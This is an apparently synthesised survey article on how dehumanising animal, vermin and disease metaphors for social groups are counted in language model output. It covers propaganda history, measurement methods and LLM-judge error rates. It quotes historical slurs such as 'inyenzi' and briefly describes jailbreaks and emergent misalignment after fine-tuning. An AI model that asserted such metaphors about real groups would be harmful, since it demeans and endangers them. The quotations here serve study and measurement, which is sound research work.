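# Animal, Vermin and Disease Metaphors for Social Groups in Language Model Text

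## The metaphors and the four kinds of model

An explicit dehumanising metaphor states that a group of people is, or behaves like, an animal, vermin, a parasite or a disease. Writers have called ethnic and religious groups apes, rats, lice, cockroaches, an infestation, a contagion and a cancer, often in propaganda that came before or during mass killing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of human text that include these metaphors, and they sometimes produce them too. How readily they do so depends on a model's training and its prompt, so any figure for the metaphors' frequency needs a description of the model.

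### Animalistic and mechanistic dehumanisation

Psychologists use "dehumanisation" to mean much more than name-calling. In *Dehumanization* (2006), Haslam reviewed a scattered literature and objected that most earlier theories never specified the humanness that a dehumanised person is supposed to lack. He proposed that people have two ideas of humanness. Uniquely human traits are those that people believe separate humans from other animals, such as civility, refinement, moral sensibility and higher cognition. Human nature consists of traits that people consider typical of humans, whether or not other animals share them, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and individual agency. In three studies from 2005, Haslam and his co-workers asked participants to rate personality traits on both kinds of humanness, and the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

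Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. Animalistic dehumanisation denies a group uniquely human traits and presents its members as animal-like. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies people human nature and presents them as objects or automata. The animalistic form goes with disgust and contempt, ranks its target below the speaker, and occurs mainly between groups, above all in ethnic conflict. The mechanistic form goes with indifference, and Haslam's examples of it come largely from medicine and technology, where those treating a patient may come to see them as a defective machine. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) still relies on this distinction.

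The definition covers only explicit metaphors within the animalistic form of dehumanization and excludes the mechanistic form entirely, so a sentence that reduces workers to robots doesn't count, however contemptuous it is. Diseases fit less neatly, since a cancer is not an animal. But Haslam treats "animal or organism metaphors" for ethnic groups together, and he cites older descriptions of people with cognitive disabilities as parasites infecting the social body. Rats and plague both evoke contamination and disgust, which is a fair reason to count the two kinds of metaphor together.

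### Nazi Germany, Rwanda and the United States

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, describe the image of Jews as a sickness in Germany's "national body" as central to Nazi antisemitism. Nazi propaganda rarely kept to one image, however. Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, cites a 1939 piece by Hermann Esser that described Jews as weeds, parasites and worms, but also as swindlers, thieves and beggars. A text that the Nazi Propaganda Office distributed in 1944 combined images of parasites and infection with accusations of slander and a desire for world domination.

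Propagandists in Rwanda often compared Tutsis to snakes, as Over notes, and also to cockroaches, or *inyenzi* in Kinyarwanda. *The Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze* (2003) is the judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda against two founders of the radio station RTLM and the editor of the newspaper *Kangura*. Its glossary lists several further senses of *inyenzi*. The word was the name of a group of refugees who set out to overthrow the government after 1959. It could also mean a sympathiser of the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army then at war with the government, and sometimes it meant any Tutsi. During the 1994 genocide, radio broadcasts blurred these senses. One witness testified that he asked an RTLM journalist why the journalist was calling the unarmed Tutsi families sheltering in an Islamic centre *inyenzi*, when they were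 the witness's neighbours. About an hour later the station announced that armed *inyenzi* were in the building, and the next morning soldiers and militiamen killed almost everyone there. According to the tribunal's summary, *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003), *inyenzi* in *Kangura* "meant, and was understood to mean, all Rwandans of Tutsi ethnicity". A reader relying only on a dictionary or a computer program relying only on a word list would miss that meaning.

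Comparisons of Black people with apes are older than either case. *Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008) traces them from early European accounts of West Africa through nineteenth-century race theory, which placed people of African descent between apes and white Europeans on a supposed evolutionary scale. Open comparisons had largely disappeared from American media by then, and the researchers tested whether the association remained. In their first experiment, they showed 121 male Stanford undergraduates photographs of Black or white men's faces, too briefly for conscious notice, then measured how soon the students could identify drawings of apes and other animals that emerged from visual noise over 41 frames. Across six studies, they found that Americans did associate Black people with apes, mostly without being aware of it, and that the association made participants more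 willing to endorse violence against a Black suspect. In press coverage of capital cases, they found more ape-related words in articles about Black convicts than in articles about white ones, and defendants whose coverage contained more of these words were more likely to be executed. This last result is a correlation, so it cannot show that the wording influenced any juror. It does show that the association can persist in vocabulary after explicit comparisons have disappeared, and a count of explicit metaphors would miss it.

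### Denying humanity or degrading humans

Philosophers and psychologists now disagree about whether someone who calls people rats thinks of them as less than human, as the word seems to imply.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith holds, in Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?*, that people who dehumanise others often conceive of them as literally subhuman. As Over summarises his theory, the dehumaniser sees a human appearance but supposes a subhuman essence behind it, and the combination makes the victim seem uncanny. In Smith's theory, this belief weakens the ordinary inhibition against doing harm.

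Kate Manne, whom Smith regards as the most influential of the sceptics, disputes the underlying assumption, which she calls "humanism", that people who appreciated their common humanity with others would find it hard to mistreat them. In a newspaper essay on the shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, quoted in Daily Nous' *The Moral Psychology of Racist Brutality*, she wrote that dehumanisation increasingly seemed to her "merely a symptom of the problem". She argues that perpetrators humiliate their victims, force them to watch one another die and make public examples of them, and that it would be pointless to do any of this to a rat.

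Over developed this line of thought into a set of challenges for psychologists, several of which apply directly to text. Propagandists who call people vermin also call them criminals and traitors, which rats cannot be. Animal comparisons can be compliments, as with Richard the Lionheart, and American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Associating two things is also different from believing they are alike. Over proposes instead that these metaphors are efficient insults. "Enemy" conveys a threat, whereas "louse" also conveys contamination, low status and the idea that all members of the group are the same. The choice of animal also suggests how to treat the group, such as enslavement for people compared to oxen and extermination for those compared to cockroaches.

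Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that Over had attacked an "unrecognizable straw man". Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also thought her challenges exaggerated what researchers claim, but found her positive suggestions useful. Smith accepts that perpetrators acknowledge their victims' humanity, but argues that people can think of others as both human and subhuman at the same time.

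To study the question quantitatively, Landry and colleagues collected the passages about Jews from 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda, some 57,000 words from 1927 to 1945, and counted words for two sorts of mental state. Words for experience, such as *hurt* and *enjoy*, became rarer in the years before July 1941, when they date the start of the Holocaust. Words for agency, such as *plan* and *think*, held roughly steady until then and rose afterwards. We would expect the decline if propagandists were denying their victims an inner life, and the rise fits Over's picture of a cunning and therefore human enemy. But the evidence is thin. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and the gaps are worst before 1941, when the decline reportedly occurred. The question was still open in 2024, when Phi Beta Kappa's *2024 Lebowitz Prize* (2024) went jointly to Manne and Smith as holders of contrasting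 views.

Counting metaphors can therefore show only that a language model has learned them and will use them under stated conditions. Even on an account like Smith's, the same words may come from someone who holds the belief or from someone who only wants to wound. Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* makes this distinction and adds that a person can dehumanise others without ever calling them subhuman. If Over is right, vermin terms are one device among many, and a text that replaced every "rat" with "traitor" would contain no vermin terms to count but might do comparable harm. There is also no agreed test for whether a language model regards people in any particular way.

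### From base model to fine-tuned model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text from the web, books and other sources. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the result is a base model, which has not been trained to be helpful or polite. It continues a text in whatever way its training material makes likely, so it tends to continue an encyclopaedia entry with more encyclopaedic text and an abusive forum thread with more abuse.

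Developers then train the base model further to make an assistant. They usually start with example conversations that show good answers, then use comparisons in which people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Some of the training material pairs harmful requests with refusals, and this part of the process is called refusal training. The result is a safety-tuned assistant. This further training changes which answers the model tends to give, but it does not normally include a step that finds and erases what the model learned earlier about vermin metaphors. Erasing all of it would be a loss, because an assistant that did not know what *inyenzi* meant in 1994 could not explain the genocide to a student or recognise the word in a post that a moderator asked it to check.

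A jailbreak is one of two ways around the safeguards. The user words the request so that the assistant complies when it would ordinarily decline, and the model's weights don't change. So if a jailbroken model describes a group as a plague, the assistant could already write that sentence, unless the prompt supplied the metaphor for the model to copy.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new data, so the effect carries over into every later conversation. It requires access to the weights or to a company's fine-tuning service. Narrow fine-tuning uses a small dataset about a single task. If the data contain hateful text, the model may have learned its metaphors there. A model can also become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on data that have nothing to do with social groups. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. This case is more informative because a vermin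 metaphor in the model's output cannot have come from the new data. Its content must come from earlier training, even though fine-tuning changed how likely the model is to produce it.

### The metaphor as an object of measurement

Most studies of these models count hateful text in general. The hate rate is the share of outputs that a labeller marks as hateful, which includes threats, slurs, calls for exclusion and much else. The metaphor rate is the share of outputs that use an explicit dehumanising metaphor. It is narrower and less often reported. Neither rate can replace the other, because a model's hate rate could fall by half while its metaphor rate stayed the same.

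The narrower figure is useful partly because a reader can point to the metaphor in a sentence. The metaphor pairs a group with an animal or a disease, and two people who disagree about politics can usually agree that the sentence contains both. Other components of dehumanisation are harder to identify. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) studied thirty years of *New York Times* writing about LGBTQ people. They examined the vermin metaphor alongside negative evaluation, denial of agency and moral disgust, and had to infer each from indirect signs in the vocabulary.

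The metaphors also appear regularly in human hate speech. In addition to the older examples from *Kangura* and Esser, *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023) cites more recent descriptions of Roma people in Hungary as animals and political leaders' talk of "swarms" of migrants. The metaphors' share of all hate speech is less certain. Over asked for systematic content analyses because scholars who look for vermin metaphors tend to find them.

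Studying these metaphors has a further advantage for safety-tuned assistants, because there is little room to argue that an assistant's use of one is a matter of taste. Developers commonly train assistants to decline to write hateful statements about ethnic and religious groups, and a sentence calling such a group vermin is a clear example. A metaphor of this kind that a model still writes after safety training is a residual occurrence.

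These metaphors differ from slurs, stereotypes and denials of mental life. A slur is a derogatory name for a group and need not involve a comparison, although *inyenzi* was both a slur and a metaphor. A stereotype assigns a group a trait that only a human being could have, such as laziness or criminality. *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation* (Epstein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar boundary for Meta's image generators. It puts pictures that merge people with animals or mythical creatures in one category and has three others: merging people with food or objects, linking them with negative ideas such as crime, and showing them as strange or abnormal. Denial of mental life is subtler still and does not require mentioning an animal. Haslam describes research by Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues in which people credited their own group with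 more of the complex, uniquely human emotions than they credited to outsiders.

The last distinction is between using a metaphor, which means asserting it, and mentioning it, which means quoting, reporting or condemning it. The Rwanda judgment repeatedly prints the word for cockroach without calling anyone a cockroach, but a program that searched for the word would flag both the judgment and the broadcasts. Assistants often mention these metaphors too, in history answers, content moderation and refusals that repeat the offending phrase. Fiction is harder to label. When a user asks for a villain's speech and the villain calls his enemies lice, the character uses the metaphor but the story as a whole may condemn it, so two careful labellers can reasonably classify the passage differently.

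## How the metaphors are counted

To measure a metaphor rate, researchers have to separate the texts that use a metaphor from thousands that don't. For example, "The islanders are rats", said of an imaginary people, uses the metaphor. "The islanders trap rats in their barns" also contains the words "islanders" and "rats" but is literal. "The minister called the islanders rats" reports someone else's use of the metaphor, "The islanders are not rats" negates it, and "Nobody should call the islanders rats" is counter-speech, or speech that opposes hateful language. A person can easily sort these five sentences, but a study may involve hundreds of thousands of texts, so researchers use software for most of the sorting.

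The main tools for counting these metaphors are word lists, measures of similarity between word vectors, scores that combine word-level and document-level evidence, and language models used as judges. Researchers developed most of these tools for newspapers and social media, and the error rates below all come from human-written text. These rates may not hold for an assistant's output, which often mentions the metaphors without using them.

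### Word lists

The simplest method checks each text against a list of offensive terms. A program looks up every word in the text and flags the text if it finds a match. The reported rate is the share of texts flagged. A common choice of list is HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in many languages. HONEST, an early test of base models, uses it to score how a model finishes a sentence. HurtLex has a category for animal names, but it also has categories for ethnic slurs, insults about disability and words for crimes, so a count over the whole lexicon measures offensive vocabulary in general. Counting only the animal category would come closer to a metaphor rate, but it would leave out diseases.

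A search for "rats" flags all five sentences about the islanders, four of them wrongly. Requiring a group's name in the same sentence doesn't help, because all five contain one. A rule that skips any sentence with "not" would remove only one of the four errors.

More elaborate lists also fail on negation. For other parts of their study of the *New York Times*, Mendelsohn and colleagues used a lexicon that rates 900 verbs by how a writer who uses them seems to feel about the verb's subject and object. One paragraph from 1986 reported a Supreme Court decision that the Constitution does not protect private homosexual relations. It scored a strongly positive 0.73, because writers usually think well of the things they say someone protects. A paragraph from 2011 reported a judge's remark that opponents of same-sex marriage had never managed to prove that it harmed them. That paragraph scored −0.87,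 the lowest score in the lexicon, because of the verb *harmed*.

Word lists also miss metaphors that name no animal, such as a sentence about islanders who scurry out of their holes at night. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025) say that another researcher's term list, published earlier that year, works for explicit language but tends to miss what a writer only implies. This is the smaller problem for explicit metaphors, since most of them name the animal or the disease, although coded words such as *inyenzi* are an exception.

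The method is at least easy to check. Two people who run the same list on the same texts get the same count, and a reader can see why the program flagged each text. A list is therefore a reasonable first filter if people then read the texts it flags.

### Similarity between word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the words that appear near a given word in a body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors roughly measures how closely the text associates the two words. Mendelsohn and colleagues used this property to look for the vermin metaphor where no writer states it.

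Their input was the newspaper's text from 1986 to 2015. They trained a set of vectors for each year with a program called word2vec, then averaged the vectors of *vermin*, *rodent*, *rat*, *mice*, *cockroaches*, *termite*, *bedbug*, *fleas* and some of their other forms. Frequent words counted for more in the average:

V = Σ f(w) · v(w) / Σ f(w)

Here v(w) is the vector of the word w, f(w) is how often the word occurs, and V stands for the idea of vermin. They built a vector g for each group's name in the same way, combining *gay* with *gays*, for example. Their measure of association is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

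cos(g, V) = (g · V) / (|g| |V|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. This gives one number per group name per year. Every LGBTQ label tested was closer to vermin than *American* was. *Gay* moved away from vermin over the thirty years, while *homosexual* did not change significantly.

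Word2vec gives each spelling a single vector, whatever the word means in a given sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues left out the singulars *mouse* and *flea* because other senses of those words were more common in the newspaper, presumably computer mice and flea markets. Literal uses of the remaining words still went into the average.

Quotation and counter-speech are a more serious difficulty. Each of the five sentences about the islanders puts "islanders" next to "rats", which pushes the two words' vectors together. In the *New York Times*, the researchers found no writer who directly compared LGBTQ people to vermin. Only three of nearly 94,000 paragraphs about LGBTQ people mentioned the comparison explicitly, all to criticise it. One quoted an activist who called equating gay men with vermin "appalling". The newspaper's metaphor rate was therefore zero on their reading, although its vectors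 showed an association.

News events also shift the vectors. After the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, in October 1998, *wyoming* became one of the 500 words closest to *gay*, and the words around LGBTQ labels were more negative in 1999 than in almost any other year. So reports of violence against a group can look like hostility towards it. The researchers knew their methods could not separate the two. When they prepared paragraphs for human readers to assess, they sorted the paragraphs by hand according to whether the main viewpoint belonged to the author, a person quoted, or someone the author described.

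The method also needs a lot of text. Saffari and colleagues adapted the vermin vector to single social media posts and tested it on a set in which exactly half the posts were dehumanising. The adapted method classified 53.5% of the posts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying the method to a language model would require enough output to train new vectors. The result would measure how strongly the output associates a group with vermin, not how often the model uses the metaphor.

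### Combining words and documents

In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) individually scored 400,000 tweets about immigration that Americans posted in 2018 and 2019. Each tweet received a score for seven concepts: animal, vermin, parasite, water, war, commodity and physical pressure. Only the first three are explicit dehumanising metaphors. Disease has no category of its own, so *virus* and *plague* count towards vermin and *cancer* counts towards parasite.

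Half of the method works on words. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to list the metaphorical words in each tweet and match each to a concept or to none. They then divided the number of matches by the logarithm of the tweet's length:

word score = (metaphors for the concept) / log(words in the tweet + 1)

A six-word tweet with one water metaphor scores 1/log 7, or about 0.51. Two metaphors in eight words are more striking than two in forty, but probably not five times more striking, so the score uses a logarithm to reduce the effect of length.

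The other half of the score is based on the whole document. A second program turns the tweet into a single vector and takes its cosine with a vector for the concept. At first the researchers built the concept's vector from its name alone, but this picked up literal uses, such as migrants crossing the sea for the concept of water. They therefore wrote 104 short sentences that have a metaphorical sense and hardly any other content, such as "They flood in" and "They infest it", and averaged their vectors instead. The final score for a concept is the word score plus the document score.

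To test the method, Mendelsohn and Budak paid Americans to label 1,600 tweets, with about eight people reading each one. The readers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers, who had tried the task first, scored 0.67. Mendelsohn and Budak counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30% of its readers did, then measured how often the method scored a metaphorical tweet above one without the metaphor. Guessing would give 50%. The method reached 89% for water, 81% for animals and 80% for parasites, but only 71% for vermin. For vermin, document similarity alone reached 70% and GPT-4o's word scores alone reached 55%, so the word scores added little.

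*Not all ANIMALs are equal* (Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann, 2026) reports a related weakness in two large language models, which marked far too many words as metaphors when asked to find every metaphor in general English text. About 22% of the words tested were metaphorical. The models' F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.33, against 0.77 for a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged words that are metaphors) with recall (the share of metaphors that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1. On two other test sets, which contained only verbs, the large models matched or beat the small one. The general text is closer to the model output that a study would have to label, because most of its words are literal.

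Mendelsohn and Budak's method is not designed to distinguish tweets that use a metaphor from tweets that mention someone else's use of it. Two of the top-scoring vermin tweets they print are a headline reporting that a politician once compared immigration policy to exterminating rats, and a complaint that the president had described immigrants as an infestation. The researchers told their human readers to judge the language of a tweet and ignore its writer's stance, so a high score for such a tweet counts as a success in their test. The accuracy figures therefore do not measure how well the method handles quotation or counter-speech.

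In Mendelsohn and Budak's study, strongly liberal authors scored higher for creature metaphors than moderate liberals, but this does not necessarily mean that they dehumanise immigrants more. When the researchers read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each concept, they found that some embraced the metaphor. Others sympathised with migrants whom officials "cage... like animals", quoted conservatives to condemn them, or turned the insult on an opponent, as when one author called Melania Trump a tick. The researchers suspect that even critical quotation helps keep a metaphor in circulation. They may be right, but because a critical quotation only mentions the metaphor, it should not count towards a metaphor rate.

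Otmakhova and colleagues note that two metaphors from the same source can portray a group differently. They found that conservatives writing about immigration favour words that suggest something uncontrollable, while liberals choose words that are neutral or present migrants as victims. A total for "animal" counts both kinds of use together. The scores also have no natural cut-off, so anyone calculating a rate must choose a threshold, and a lower threshold gives a higher rate.

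### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives a text with instructions and returns a label, sometimes with an explanation. It is now the obvious choice for sorting large numbers of outputs, because it uses the whole sentence and could in principle label all five sentences about the islanders correctly.

Saffari and colleagues tested four judges: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used a public collection of 41,000 social media posts labelled by type of hate, including 906 labelled as dehumanisation. In the collection, dehumanisation means content that "perceives or treats people as less than human", with leeches, cockroaches, germs and rats as typical comparisons. The label is therefore somewhat broader than explicit metaphor. In one test, the researchers mixed the 906 posts with an equal number drawn at random from the collection, some hateful and some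 harmless. In a harder test, they mixed them with 906 posts that were hateful in other ways, such as insults or threats.

Claude did best, with 84.6% of its labels correct in the first test and 78.4% in the second. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 50% on both, no better than chance. Much stronger models have been released since, and a current one might well do better. In the harder test, Claude wrongly flagged 318 of the 906 posts (35%) as dehumanising, and 283 of these were ordinary insults. If a judge can't reliably distinguish insults from dehumanising statements, its "dehumanisation rate" partly measures insults and so moves closer to the hate rate.

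Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Saffari and colleagues gave the judge either five examples or none, swapped one set of examples for another, and in some prompts asked it to distinguish "blatant" from "subtle" dehumanisation. Their published accuracy and F1 scores can be used to calculate the share of posts Claude flagged in the harder test, where the correct share was 50% for every prompt.

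| Instructions to Claude | Posts flagged | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, yes or no | 92% | 54% |
| Five examples, only "blatant" counts | 64% | 78% |
| The same five examples, "subtle" also counts | 94% | 54% |
| Five different examples, only "blatant" counts | 74% | 71% |

The second and third rows use the same labels from Claude. The apparent rate rose by 30 percentage points between them because the researchers changed which labels they counted. Replacing the five examples raised it by 10 points.

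The wording of the prompts also matters for quotations. The prompt without examples asked whether "the author" dehumanised a group. The prompts with examples asked whether the group was subject to any form of dehumanisation, without mentioning the author. A judge that followed the second wording literally could flag "The minister called the islanders rats", since the minister does dehumanise the islanders. Neither test has separate results for quotation, negation or counter-speech, and the harder one contains only hateful posts, so it is unknown how often these four judges would mistake a mention of a metaphor for a use of it.

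Judges make different errors for different groups. Mistral often wrongly flagged hateful posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanising, and more often missed dehumanisation of refugees and South Asians. If a study with such a judge found that a language model dehumanised gay men more than refugees, the judge's errors alone might account for the difference. Implied comparisons were also hard to detect. A post joking that dogs are smarter than a certain group went undetected under two of the three prompts.

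More exact instructions might reduce these errors. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues at Microsoft and Cornell had a language model break broad concepts down into templates with slots to fill. One template for hateful rhetoric covers text that portrays a protected group as something subhuman. The slot for the subhuman thing can take five values: animal, vermin or insect, disease or filth, object or machine, and demon or monster. Each value comes with an example that qualifies and one that doesn't. For vermin, the one that doesn't is "Rats spread disease."

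This division suits the metaphor rate well. A judge that had to name the value could report animals, vermin and diseases separately, and a researcher could leave out machines and demons, which fall outside the definition. The counter-examples cover literal uses but not quotation. A second version of the schema, which came from a more elaborate process with several simulated experts, includes "quotation without condemnation" as a way of disguising hate. But it merges animals, vermin and disease into a single value, so neither version has everything a count of metaphors needs.

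Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether judges or people label texts more accurately with the schema. The expert who assessed the material on hate, a co-author, gave both versions 1 out of 5 for clarity, the lowest mark, and 2 out of 5 for how easily someone could turn them into a measurement.

### A worked example of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a badly wrong rate when the metaphor is rare. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) used the model Qwen3-14B to label 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X during the 2024 US presidential election. One of the six labels was dehumanisation, which they defined broadly as denying a target's humanity, individuality, agency or moral standing. Their example is the false story that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's pets, which compares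 nobody to an animal. The figures therefore cover a wider category than explicit metaphor, though the arithmetic would be the same for either.

The researchers checked the judge against 100 posts that people had labelled for dehumanisation, 33 of them positive and 67 negative. Its precision was 0.714, its recall was 0.909, and its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.683. These figures are consistent with 30 correct flags, 12 false alarms, 3 misses and 55 correct negatives. The judge did far better than chance but fell short of the agreement between two trained people, who had reached a kappa of 0.823 when labelling posts independently.

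The judge wrongly flagged 12 of the 67 negative posts, a false-positive rate of about 18%. Suppose a study runs it on 10,000 language model outputs, of which 100, or 1%, are dehumanising. The judge would find about 91 of the 100, but it would also flag 18% of the other 9,900, or about 1,770 texts. The study would report a rate of about 19% instead of 1%, and only about one flag in twenty would be correct. Precision was much higher on the test posts, at 0.714, because a third of them were positive, and precision falls as positives become rarer.

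If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Let p be the true rate, q the share of texts that the judge flags, TPR the true-positive rate (the same thing as recall) and FPR the false-positive rate. The flags consist of the real cases that the judge catches and the other texts that it flags by mistake:

q = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

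In the example, (0.186 − 0.179) / (0.909 − 0.179) returns the true rate of 0.01. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one has a large effect on the result. If the estimated false-positive rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate moves by about 1.4 points, more than the whole true rate. An estimate from 67 posts has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 29%, so the same share of flags could give a corrected rate anywhere from 10% to minus 16%. This uncertainty matters less when the metaphors are common. If a third of the outputs were dehumanising, the corrected rate would be between about 21% and 39%, which is imprecise but usable.

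The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors as often on the new texts as it did on the test posts. This assumption fails badly on Gerard and colleagues' own corpus, where their judge labelled only 0.57% of TikTok posts, 0.47% of Twitter/X posts and 0.27% of Truth Social posts as dehumanising. A judge with an 18% false-positive rate would have flagged far more, and with these figures the formula gives an impossible true rate of about minus 24%. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate across the whole corpus cannot have been much above half a percent.

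The likely reason is the choice of test posts. The researchers used another model to find probable positives because a random sample would have contained hardly any. Many of the negatives in the test may therefore have been near misses, which are harder to label than an ordinary post about the election. Gerard and colleagues state that the test set is for checking the judge, not for estimating how common each kind of rhetoric is. Still, their corpus could have a false-positive rate of 0.3% and a true rate of 0.2%, or the reverse, and we could not tell which from the test.

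For rare metaphors, a researcher therefore needs a large random sample of outputs from the model under study. Even if the judge raised no false alarms on 3,000 negatives, that would only show that its false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%. Having people read every flagged text often takes less work. In the example, they would read about 1,860 flagged outputs to find the 91 real cases, plus a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the judge missed.

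Comparisons between two models are safer if the judge makes the same errors on both, because the false alarms then largely cancel out. The errors are unlikely to match for a base model and an assistant. If the assistant often quotes metaphors to reject them, the judge has more chances to raise false alarms, so it may overstate the assistant's rate by more than the base model's.

### Prompts, sampling and refusals

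Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate for a model would depend on how researchers collected its outputs. The prompt usually matters most. Researchers who ask a model to describe a group's history will find fewer vermin metaphors than researchers who give it the start of an abusive post. In many studies, researchers choose prompts that are likely to produce hate. This is sensible for finding failures, but the resulting rate applies to those prompts and not to everyday use. The model may also copy a metaphor that is already in the prompt, which makes the result harder to interpret.

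Sampling settings, mainly temperature, control how the software picks each word from the probabilities that the model assigns. At zero, the software always takes the most probable next word, so the same prompt gives essentially the same output every time. At higher temperatures it sometimes takes less probable words. If a model answers a question with a vermin metaphor once in a hundred tries at an ordinary temperature, the metaphor will probably never appear at zero, and a study would report a rate of 0%. A temperature of zero can therefore hide rare behaviour in the model under study. Saffari and colleagues and Gerard and colleagues used zero for their judges, where it makes the labels easier to reproduce.

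The measured rate also depends on how many answers are sampled per prompt. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing the metaphor, the chance that at least one of ten answers contains it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. For a hundred answers it is 63%. A study that counts a prompt as a failure when any answer fails will report a much higher figure for the same model than one that counts individual answers. Longer outputs also raise the rate, because they give the model more opportunities to use the metaphor.

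Whether a study counts refusals can change which assistant appears to use metaphors more often. Suppose researchers give two assistants the same 1,000 prompts. The first refuses 900 times and uses a metaphor in 10 of its 100 answers. The second never refuses and uses one in 40 of its 1,000 answers. Metaphors appear in 1% of the first assistant's outputs and 4% of the second's, but if refusals are excluded, the first assistant's share rises to 10% and the second's stays at 4%. The share of all outputs shows how often someone who sends these prompts would meet the metaphor, while the share of answers shows what the model tends to write when it doesn't refuse. The metaphor rate and the hate rate are both shares of all outputs, so if a study excludes refusals, readers need to know how many there were to convert its figures to these rates.

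Whether refusals count in the total makes little difference for a base model, which rarely declines anything. It can have a very large effect on the rate for a safety-tuned assistant, and on the comparison between an assistant and its jailbroken version. Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of prompts and uses these metaphors in 10% of its answers, which is 1% of all outputs. If a jailbreak stopped the refusals and the metaphors stayed equally common in its answers, the rate would rise to 10% of all outputs but remain at 10% of answers. A study would therefore report a tenfold increase if it counted refusals and no change if it left them out.

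Word lists also count some refusals as metaphors by mistake, such as a reply in which an assistant says it won't describe the islanders as rats. Other replies open with a warning and then comply, so researchers need a rule for these before they start counting.

No published study appears to have used a single method to count metaphors in text from base models, safety-tuned assistants, jailbroken models and narrowly fine-tuned models. Comparisons across all four have to combine studies that used different counting methods, prompts and denominators, and a gap between two published rates may come from any of these differences as easily as from the models' training.

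## What base models write about groups

A base model has no single metaphor rate. It has some probability of continuing each opening with a metaphor, and a study reports the average over whichever openings the researchers chose:

R = Σ w(x) · P(m | x)

Here x is an opening, w(x) is its share of the prompts, and P(m | x) is the probability that the model's continuation uses a metaphor. Training pushes P(m | x) towards the rate at which writers in the training data used a metaphor after similar openings.

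In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) measured how much a text's opening affects whether base models produce hateful and violent text in general. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each one at the point most likely to draw out harmful text, and had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue the first part. A GPT-4o-based judge labelled the results. After harmless openings, 1.0% of the texts promoted hate or violence. The share was 7.3% for a middle group of openings that included neutral discussion of the subject, such as news reports, and 64.8% for openings that themselves promoted hate or violence.

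The published rate for the same six models could therefore be 1% or 65%, depending on the prompts. The higher figure partly reflects the prompts, because the judge read the opening and the continuation together. In about a third of these cases, the judge no longer applied the label once the model had added its text. The judge also made many errors on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61 on web pages that experts had labelled. Mendu and colleagues attribute these errors to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them.

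### Counts of animal words

The earliest count of animal words in this kind of output appears to come from Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*. They combined 28 subjects, such as "the woman" and "the boys", with 15 unfinished predicates, such as "dreams of being a", to make 420 sentences in each of six languages. They collected each model's 20 most probable completions for every sentence and looked up the words in HurtLex, the lexicon of offensive terms. The overall score is the share of completions that contain a listed word:

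HONEST = (completions with a listed word) / (number of sentences × 20)

The models were versions of BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Only GPT-2 is strictly a base model in the sense used here. Neither was trained as an assistant, but BERT fills in missing words rather than continuing a text.

According to the published breakdown, animal words made up about 6.2% of completions on average for both the BERT and GPT-2 families. In English, the figures were 3.9% for male subjects and 7.4% for female subjects with BERT, and 4.6% and 10.6% with GPT-2.

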